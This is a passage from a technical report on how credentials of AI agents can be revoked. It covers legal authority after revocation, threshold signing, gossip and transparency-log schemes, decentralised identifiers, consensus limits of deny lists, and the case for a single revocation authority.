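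Reid and colleagues see revocation as a further obstacle, because without a central provider nobody stays in contact with every service that might check a credential. They also think short-lived credentials are a poor fit for long-running agents, though this objection is weaker where renewal is automatic, as with SPIRE's certificates. But a self-hosted agent still needs an issuer willing to renew its credentials for as long as it runs.

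Companies can avoid needing a common issuer by agreeing to accept one another's CAs. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), eight organisations do this, and each CA may certify only its own organisation's agents. In a simulation, identity checks alone stopped 56% of attempts to use a stolen or forged certificate, and adding the rules about issuers stopped all of them. The simulation tested revocation only by removing an entire partner organisation, so it does not show how quickly the other seven would learn that a single agent's credentials had been revoked.

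A single issuer for most agents would also be hard to remove if someone stole its key, as GoDaddy's share of web certificates showed. Several issuers that follow the same rules would be safer, provided services could look up each one's revocations in the same way.

NIST has begun work on guidance. In its February concept paper, it asks whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task, and whether that identity should be tied to one organisation. Both choices affect revocation. Revoking a permanent identity can stop all of an agent's tasks, but an agent whose single-task identity is revoked can still get another for its next task. In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a blog series on agents' identity and authorization. The posts are advisory. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future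 of AI security*, the project does not aim to manage outside agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may cover them. For now, it leaves out the agents for which the lack of a common issuer matters most.

### When a revoked agent can still bind its principal

A user who revokes an agent's credential may still be responsible for what the agent does next. Common law, the judge-made law used in countries such as England, the United States and Australia, distinguishes two kinds of authority. One is *actual* authority, which comes from the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. It ends when the principal tells the agent that it is over, according to Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, which reproduces parts of an influential summary of American law.

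*Apparent* authority exists if a third party reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did (Open Casebook, *Apparent Authority*, 2025). It can therefore outlast actual authority. Blycha and colleagues cite *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879, in which the principal had presented someone to a trader as his agent and later became insane, which ended the agent's actual authority. The trader had no notice of this, and the principal remained bound.

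Suppose the restaurant tells a supplier in writing that the agent may place orders. At noon, the restaurant withdraws the agent's authority and revokes its token. The supplier caches status replies for ten minutes, so at 12:05 it still treats the token as valid and accepts an order for $4,000 of seafood. The agent no longer had actual authority, but the supplier didn't know that. The restaurant may have to pay because its own letter led the supplier to believe the agent could place orders.

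Courts developed these rules for human agents and will have to decide how far they apply to software. They are unlikely to let a company avoid responsibility just because it acted through a program. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), another case that Blycha and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That case did not involve revoked authority, so it doesn't settle the restaurant's position.

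The traditional remedy is notice. Chest of Books' *Sec 279 Termination Of Agent's Authority*, an older treatise on contracts, says that the principal must notify everyone who has dealt with the agent and anyone else the earlier relationship is likely to deceive. An AI agent may have dealt with hundreds of suppliers, so the operator should keep a list of them ready. The treatise mentions an exception for an agent authorized to perform only one act, whose authority ends without notice once the act is done. A single-use permission for one order may therefore have a legal as well as a technical advantage, if the supplier can see that it covers only that order.

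Technical records can also help establish what a third party knew. A supplier's acknowledgement of a revocation notice may be good evidence that it had notice, even if its system never enforced the revocation. If the supplier then accepted an order because its own gateway failed to apply the revocation, the restaurant would have a stronger case for refusing to pay. An expiry time in the credential helps similarly, because a supplier can hardly claim that it reasonably relied on a credential that had visibly expired.

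Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person, with gateways that check the agent's authority before each act. A contract between the companies could treat a revocation as notice from the moment the registry records it, and decide who bears any loss that occurs before the revocation reaches every gateway. Under such a contract, a supplier that ignored a failed check would struggle to argue that it had reasonably relied on the agent. Whether a registry entry also counts as notice to people outside the contract depends on legislation.

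The same proposal would delay a revocation until any remedy and notice periods in the contract had ended. That may be fair in a dispute over a late payment, but it would be dangerous if an attacker controlled the agent. The contract should therefore allow immediate suspension in an emergency and let the parties argue afterwards about whether it was justified.

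## Spreading the power to revoke over several parties

Several organisations can share the work of a central issuer by signing orders jointly, passing copies of revocations to one another, watching the issuer through public logs, or keeping a common ledger. Each method protects against some of the failures described earlier but leaves something that every verifier still depends on.

### Signing orders jointly

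In threshold signing, n parties each hold a share of one signing key, and any t of them can together produce a valid signature. Each party makes a partial signature with its share, and anyone can combine t of these into a single signature, which verifiers check against one public key. If the parties generated their shares together, nobody ever holds the whole key, and a thief with fewer than t shares can't forge a signature. Ordinary signatures also work, as Kong, James and colleagues (2026) point out in *CTng*, a design for web certificates. Each party then has its own key, and verifiers require valid signatures from t different parties.

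Suppose that three parties each have a server that is down 1% of the time, and that any two of them can sign a revocation. Signing fails only when at least two servers are down at once. If the outages are independent, the probability is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

That is about 2.6 hours a year, compared with 88 hours for one server. The threshold also determines how many parties could misuse the system.

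| Signatures required | Signing unavailable | Parties that could wrongly revoke an honest agent | Parties that could block a justified revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.0001% of the time | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3% | 3 | 1 |

A shared cloud provider can undo most of the gain in availability. Suppose each server is still down 1% of the time, but half of that downtime comes from outages at a provider that all three use. Whenever the provider fails, all three servers fail, so signing is unavailable about 0.51% of the time, or 44 hours a year. The result is almost the same if only two of the three use that provider, because its failure still leaves only one server able to sign. Placing the servers in different regions of one cloud may not help, since Google's faulty policy change crashed its systems in every region.

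Shared software, staff or procedures create similar links between the parties' keys. If all three parties generated their shares with the same flawed program, an attacker who could guess one share could probably guess the others. If they all rely on the same automated alarm, a false alarm may lead them all to approve a mistaken revocation.

Threshold signing also leaves the joint public key as a trust anchor in every verifier. If an attacker obtains t shares, someone has to replace that key everywhere, just as with a compromised root CA. Someone also has to decide which parties hold shares and when to replace one of them.

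### Why revoking may need fewer signatures than issuing

A low threshold for revoking makes it faster to stop a dangerous agent. Suppose five people can approve a revocation, and one night they respond after 1, 3, 8, 20 and 60 minutes. The order is ready after three minutes with a threshold of two, and after 20 minutes with a threshold of four. The 50 sub-agents in Deochake's example together make 100 calls a second, so before the order is ready they could make 18,000 calls with a threshold of two and 120,000 with a threshold of four.

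But with the lower threshold, any two of the five can also shut out an honest agent. They might be rivals of its owner, or an attacker might have taken over both accounts. Issuing a credential is usually less urgent than revoking one, and a wrongly issued credential can give an attacker access, so a company might require three signatures to issue and two to revoke.

If credentials are short-lived, parties can stop an agent by refusing to renew its credential. When t of n parties must sign each renewal, n − t + 1 refusals are enough. Raising the threshold t therefore makes credentials harder to issue and agents easier to stop. With five parties, three must refuse if the threshold is three, but only two if it is four.

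Outages have the same effect as refusals. If each of the five parties is independently down 1% of the time, renewals fail about 0.001% of the time with a threshold of three and 0.1% with a threshold of four. An operator who raises the issuing threshold to prevent forgery should therefore check how long the agents can work without renewal.

### Copies and gossip

As with status lists, other servers can host copies of a signed revocation list, so verifiers can still download it when the issuer's server is down. But a dishonest host can serve an old copy, and every copy goes out of date during an outage at the issuer.

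Gossip goes further by having verifiers pass revocations to one another. *Distributed Attestation Revocation in Self-Sovereign Identity* (Chotkan, Decouchant and Pouwelse, 2022) presents such a system for digital identity documents that people keep on their own phones. Every device acts as a peer and stores a list of the issuers its owner trusts.

1. An issuer publishes a numbered, signed set of revocations, each identified by a hash of the revoked credential.
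2. At regular intervals, each peer tells some of its neighbours the latest set number it has from each issuer.
3. A neighbour that trusts the issuer and has an older number requests the missing sets.
4. The neighbour checks the issuer's signature, stores the revocations and starts advertising them to others.

An issuer can revoke only its own statements about a credential, so a thief who steals one issuer's key can't revoke other issuers' statements. However, two services that trust different issuers may disagree about whether an agent's credentials are still valid.

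In a simulation, one issuer released 340,000 revocations, about the number of identity documents lost in the Netherlands each year, to a network of 100,000 peers. Full delivery took up to 160 seconds. The time appeared to grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of peers, since each peer that receives the revocations can pass them on.

A single urgent revocation should spread faster, because one hash is 32 bytes, while the 340,000 hashes total about 10.9 MB and take 1.3 seconds per transfer at the simulation's upload speed. But Chotkan and colleagues did not measure this case, and every peer in their simulation trusted the issuer and ran the protocol as intended.

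The test with an Android app was slower. One issuer sent a million revocations to three receivers, a Galaxy S10 and two emulated Pixel phones. They took between 801 and 1,066 seconds to receive them all, a rate of only 30 to 40 kB a second. Packets went missing, and a receiver could only request everything from its first missing set onwards. The sender therefore repeated sets that had already arrived, which caused more packet loss.

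A verifier that is cut off from its peers receives no new revocations. If it holds sets 1, 2 and 4, it can detect that set 3 is missing, but if it holds only sets 1 to 3, it can't detect that set 4 exists. An attacker can cause this by surrounding a verifier with peers that withhold revocations, which researchers call an eclipse attack.

Chotkan and colleagues suggest connecting directly to issuers where possible, although this restores some of the dependence on them that gossip was meant to remove. The issuer could also sign a dated message every minute with its latest set number, even when it has revoked nothing. A verifier that stopped receiving these messages could fail closed. The messages would work much like heartbeats from a parent agent, and an outage at the issuer would again stop honest agents.

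### Public logs and dishonest issuers

Copies and gossip do not help if the issuer refuses to revoke a credential. *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency* (Korzhitskii, Nemec and Carlsson, 2022) describes a scheme in which a certificate's holder requests revocation by submitting a "postcertificate" to an existing Certificate Transparency log. The CA must monitor the logs and carry out the revocation. If it doesn't, the log contains permanent public evidence of the request. The CA still has to act before any verifier refuses the certificate, so the holder has no direct power to revoke it.

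A dishonest CA can also give different verifiers different answers. It could tell most of them that it has revoked a certificate but let a few keep accepting it. Kong and colleagues call this a zombie certificate. Or it could tell only a few verifiers that a valid certificate is revoked, cutting its owner off from selected customers. Both attacks are hard to notice because each verifier sees only the answer it receives.

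CTng prevents both attacks by having monitors, the organisations that already check Certificate Transparency logs, also compare what each CA has told them about revocations. A CA keeps one bit for each certificate, as in a status list, and the procedure repeats at fixed intervals.

1. The CA signs a hash of its current list and a hash of the latest changes, and sends both to every monitor with the changes themselves.
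2. The monitors forward the signed hashes to one another and wait long enough for any conflicting version to appear.
3. If they find no conflict, they sign the update jointly with a threshold signature.
4. If the CA has signed two different updates for the same period, the two signatures together prove its misbehaviour. If it has sent nothing, the monitors can jointly sign an accusation.
5. Verifiers download the signed update from any monitor, or from a cache, and check certificates on their own machines.

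To tolerate up to f dishonest monitors, CTng requires at least 2f + 1 monitors and f + 1 signatures on each update. At least one signature therefore comes from an honest monitor, and the honest monitors can reach the threshold without the others. For example, tolerating eight dishonest monitors requires at least 17 monitors and nine signatures on each update.

In a test with 32 monitors, configured to tolerate three dishonest ones, the last honest monitor finished processing an update after about 33 seconds. Raising the tolerance to eight increased this to 67 seconds, or 35 with a more efficient way of dividing up the data. With daily updates, a verifier would download 249 kB a day to cover every revocation. The tests ran on virtual machines with synthetic certificates, so delays between real organisations could be longer.

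A revocation takes effect more slowly than the 33 seconds might suggest, because publishing and downloading each add a wait, as they do with status lists. Kong and colleagues prove an upper limit of

2P + 4ε + (3 + 3d)δ,

where P is the time between updates, ε is the largest clock error, δ is the longest message delay and d is the largest number of links between two monitors. With ten-minute updates, one-second errors and delays, and d = 2, the limit is 20 minutes and 13 seconds. Even with updates every 33 seconds, it would be well over a minute. Introspection would stop the sub-agents in Deochake's example much sooner, but it would require every service to trust the issuer's answers.

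CTng ensures that all verifiers receive the same revocation status for a certificate, but not that the status is correct. Only the issuing CA can start a revocation, and the guarantee that revoked certificates stop working assumes that this CA is honest. If it refuses to revoke a stolen certificate, or revokes a valid one for all verifiers, its updates contain no conflict and the monitors sign them. Verifiers never change a certificate's status from revoked back to valid, so the victim of a wrongful revocation needs a new certificate. An honest CA may also face an accusation if its servers fail at the wrong moment, because the monitors can detect only that no update has arrived.

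### What ledgers and decentralised identifiers still rely on

Singla's protocol uses a type of name called a decentralised identifier (DID), which is linked to a document that lists its holder's public keys. The holder can update this document with a private key. Some systems store the documents on a blockchain, a ledger kept by many computers that each hold a copy and agree on the order of entries. The record then survives the loss of any one computer, and no single operator can quietly rewrite it.

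*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) registers agents' identifiers in this way. In tests on Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain, operations took seconds and cost less than a dollar. However, an issuer signs the credentials that contain an agent's permissions, and the security analysis assumes that both this issuer and the party that registers the agent behave correctly. A thief who steals a key authorized to update the document may also be able to replace the owner's keys, and every copy of the ledger would record the change.

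*Beyond DNS* proposes the NANDA index, a directory for finding agents. The index returns a short signed record that points to a longer description of the agent, called AgentFacts, whose claims are signed by credential issuers. Companies, governments and cloud providers can each run part of the index. A companion paper, *Upgrade or Switch* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025), argues that web revocation lists and OCSP are too slow for agents, and that platforms hosting many agents under one domain can become single points of failure.

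The index still has to work with such platforms. Some entries point only to a company's own registry, so if that registry fails, nobody can find the agents behind it through the index. Each record also depends on the signature of the index's resolver, the server that answers lookups. The example record can stay in a cache for an hour. Once two agents have connected, they don't need the index again until their session expires. This protects them from an outage, but removing an agent from the index doesn't end its existing sessions.

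*Beyond DNS* promises revocation in under a second, partly through credentials that last less than five minutes. Short lifetimes alone cannot achieve this, because a credential could keep working for minutes after it is revoked. The proposal also uses status lists, but verifiers would have to refresh them more than once a second to meet that target. It spreads trust more widely by letting a client require at least two independent audits of an agent before dealing with it, so one dishonest auditor is not enough to make the agent acceptable.

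*OpenAgenet* uses decentralised identifiers and allows many organisations to register agents and run search services. These organisations all depend on a "Root platform", which authorises them, verifies what they submit and distributes the results. The paper leaves coordination between several such platforms to future work.

| Design | What several parties share | What remains central |
|---|---|---|
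| AgentDID | The ledger of identifiers | The issuer of each agent's credentials |
| NANDA index | Directories and the hosting of agents' descriptions | Resolver keys, company registries and accepted issuers |
| OpenAgenet | Registration and search | The Root platform |

Decentralised identifiers reduce one kind of dependence, because an agent can keep its name when it changes providers or its provider closes. But a service's operator still needs to know whose statements about the agent to believe, and the party that makes those statements can refuse to withdraw them.

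### Why a list of revoked agents needs more agreement

When several computers hold copies of the same data, they may also disagree about the order of events. Suppose an operator revokes an agent's access on one copy of a shared document while the agent edits another. When the copies next exchange changes, the system must decide whether to keep the edit. *GUARDTs* (2026), a paper on access control for such shared data, concludes that revocation needs more nuanced rules when reads and writes happen at the same time. It cites a proof that a file system cannot enforce standard file permissions without a single agreed order of events.

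In *The Synchronization Power (Consensus Number) of Access-Control Objects*, Frey, Gestin and Raynal (2023) calculated how much agreement two kinds of list require. An allow list gives access only to items that managers have added, while a deny list gives access to everything until a manager adds it.

Their measure, the consensus number, comes from the consensus problem, in which several processes each propose a value and must all settle on one of the proposals. Each process must finish even if others crash or run very slowly. The consensus number of an object, such as a shared list, is the largest number of processes that can solve this problem using the object and ordinary shared memory. An allow list has consensus number 1, so processes can build one without solving consensus. A deny list has consensus number k, where k is the number of processes that are allowed to check that an item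 has not been revoked.

The difference comes entirely from what the researchers call the anti-flickering property. A newly approved agent that is let in, refused and then let in again loses some time without harming security, but a revoked agent that gets back in after being refused can do damage. A deny list is therefore defined so that once one check fails because of a revocation, every later check of the same item also fails, whichever process carries it out.

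The proof shows that k processes could use a deny list to solve consensus. The list also records which processes have passed each check.

1. Each process writes its proposal in shared memory and then checks an item, here called item 0, that nobody has revoked yet.
2. It revokes item 0 and repeats the check until it fails.
3. No process can now pass the check, so the record of those that did is final.
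4. Every process reads this record and applies the same rule, such as taking the proposal of the lowest-numbered process in it.

The first check came before any revocation, so at least one process must have passed. All the processes therefore choose the same proposal. For the other half of the proof, Frey and colleagues build a deny list from consensus among k processes, which agree on the order of the checks and on which version of the list applies to each one.

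The theorem assumes that processes communicate through shared memory, can run arbitrarily slowly, and may crash but otherwise follow the protocol. It also assumes that the sets of managers and checking processes are fixed, and that managers can only add items to a list. Real services exchange messages over a network, where the consensus number has no exact equivalent, although the researchers argue that it still shows which processes need to coordinate.

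An allow list loses its advantage if managers can also remove items. They could list every possible agent at the start, and removing one would then be the same as revoking it. Such a list has consensus number k as well. If several managers can change the same entries, they also need to agree among themselves.

In Deochake's example, three services check the sub-agents' tokens, so at most those three would have to agree, however many agents there are. A ledger on which thousands of computers agree would require far more coordination than necessary. Frey and colleagues criticize Sovrin, an identity system that keeps its revocation records on a blockchain, for this. The issuer alone manages each list, and each proof concerns only the user and the service checking it, so agreement between the user and that service would be enough.

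Under the theorem, a revocation list can still avoid consensus by giving up the anti-flickering guarantee, as ordinary status lists do. If three services refresh their copies of the list every 30 seconds but at different moments, one may refuse a sub-agent while another accepts it for up to 30 seconds longer. Most companies can probably tolerate that inconsistency.

Short-lived credentials are another way to avoid the problem. Each renewal adds a new permission and the old one expires, so nobody has to remove anything. This relies on reasonably accurate clocks, which the theorem's model does not include, and services with slightly different clocks may still disagree briefly about whether a credential has expired.

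Agreement on the order of events also doesn't guarantee that a revocation takes full effect within a set time. The definition in *Auditable Shared Objects* (2025), a later paper on deny lists, allows only a finite number of checks to succeed after a revocation, but that number could be very large. Many consensus methods make progress only while messages arrive within a reasonable time, so services that require agreement may have to stop accepting agents when the network between them fails.

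### The case for keeping one authority

A single authorization server can provide the anti-flickering guarantee much more simply. If every service queries it on each call and caches nothing, the server puts all queries and revocations in one order. Once it has marked a token as revoked, every later query returns "revoked". The services need no consensus protocol, but they all depend on that one server.

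One authority can also decide faster. Mozilla blocked eMudhra's weak certificates in Firefox less than three hours after receiving the report, without needing other browser makers to agree. A group has to wait for enough members to read the evidence, and some may be asleep or want to consult a lawyer first.

Responsibility is also clearer with a single issuer. If that issuer ignores a justified request to revoke, the agent's operator knows whom to blame and, with a suitable contract, whom to sue. If the request needed three of five signatures and got two, each of the three parties that didn't sign can say that its signature wasn't strictly necessary. In many threshold schemes, the finished signature doesn't show who took part, so the group needs a separate record of each member's decision.

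Running a group is also more work, because each member must protect its share of the key, keep its servers available and practise replacing a lost share. The members need different cloud providers, and ideally different software, or they may all fail together. A small company that runs its own agents and services may get more protection from a tested backup server and a well-guarded key than from a ledger it doesn't fully understand.

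The same company could still require two people for the orders that would do the most harm if they were wrong. One on-call engineer could suspend a single agent and its sub-agents, while revoking every agent's credentials or restoring an agent after an attack would need approval from two of three administrators. In Deochake's example, the engineer could stop the orchestrator and its 50 sub-agents immediately.

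The company must also decide what happens if nobody reviews the suspension. Coding agents that produce flawed patches should stay suspended until two administrators agree to restore them. For an agent that manages a city's water distribution, a long suspension may be dangerous, so the engineer's order could expire after an hour unless a second person confirms it.
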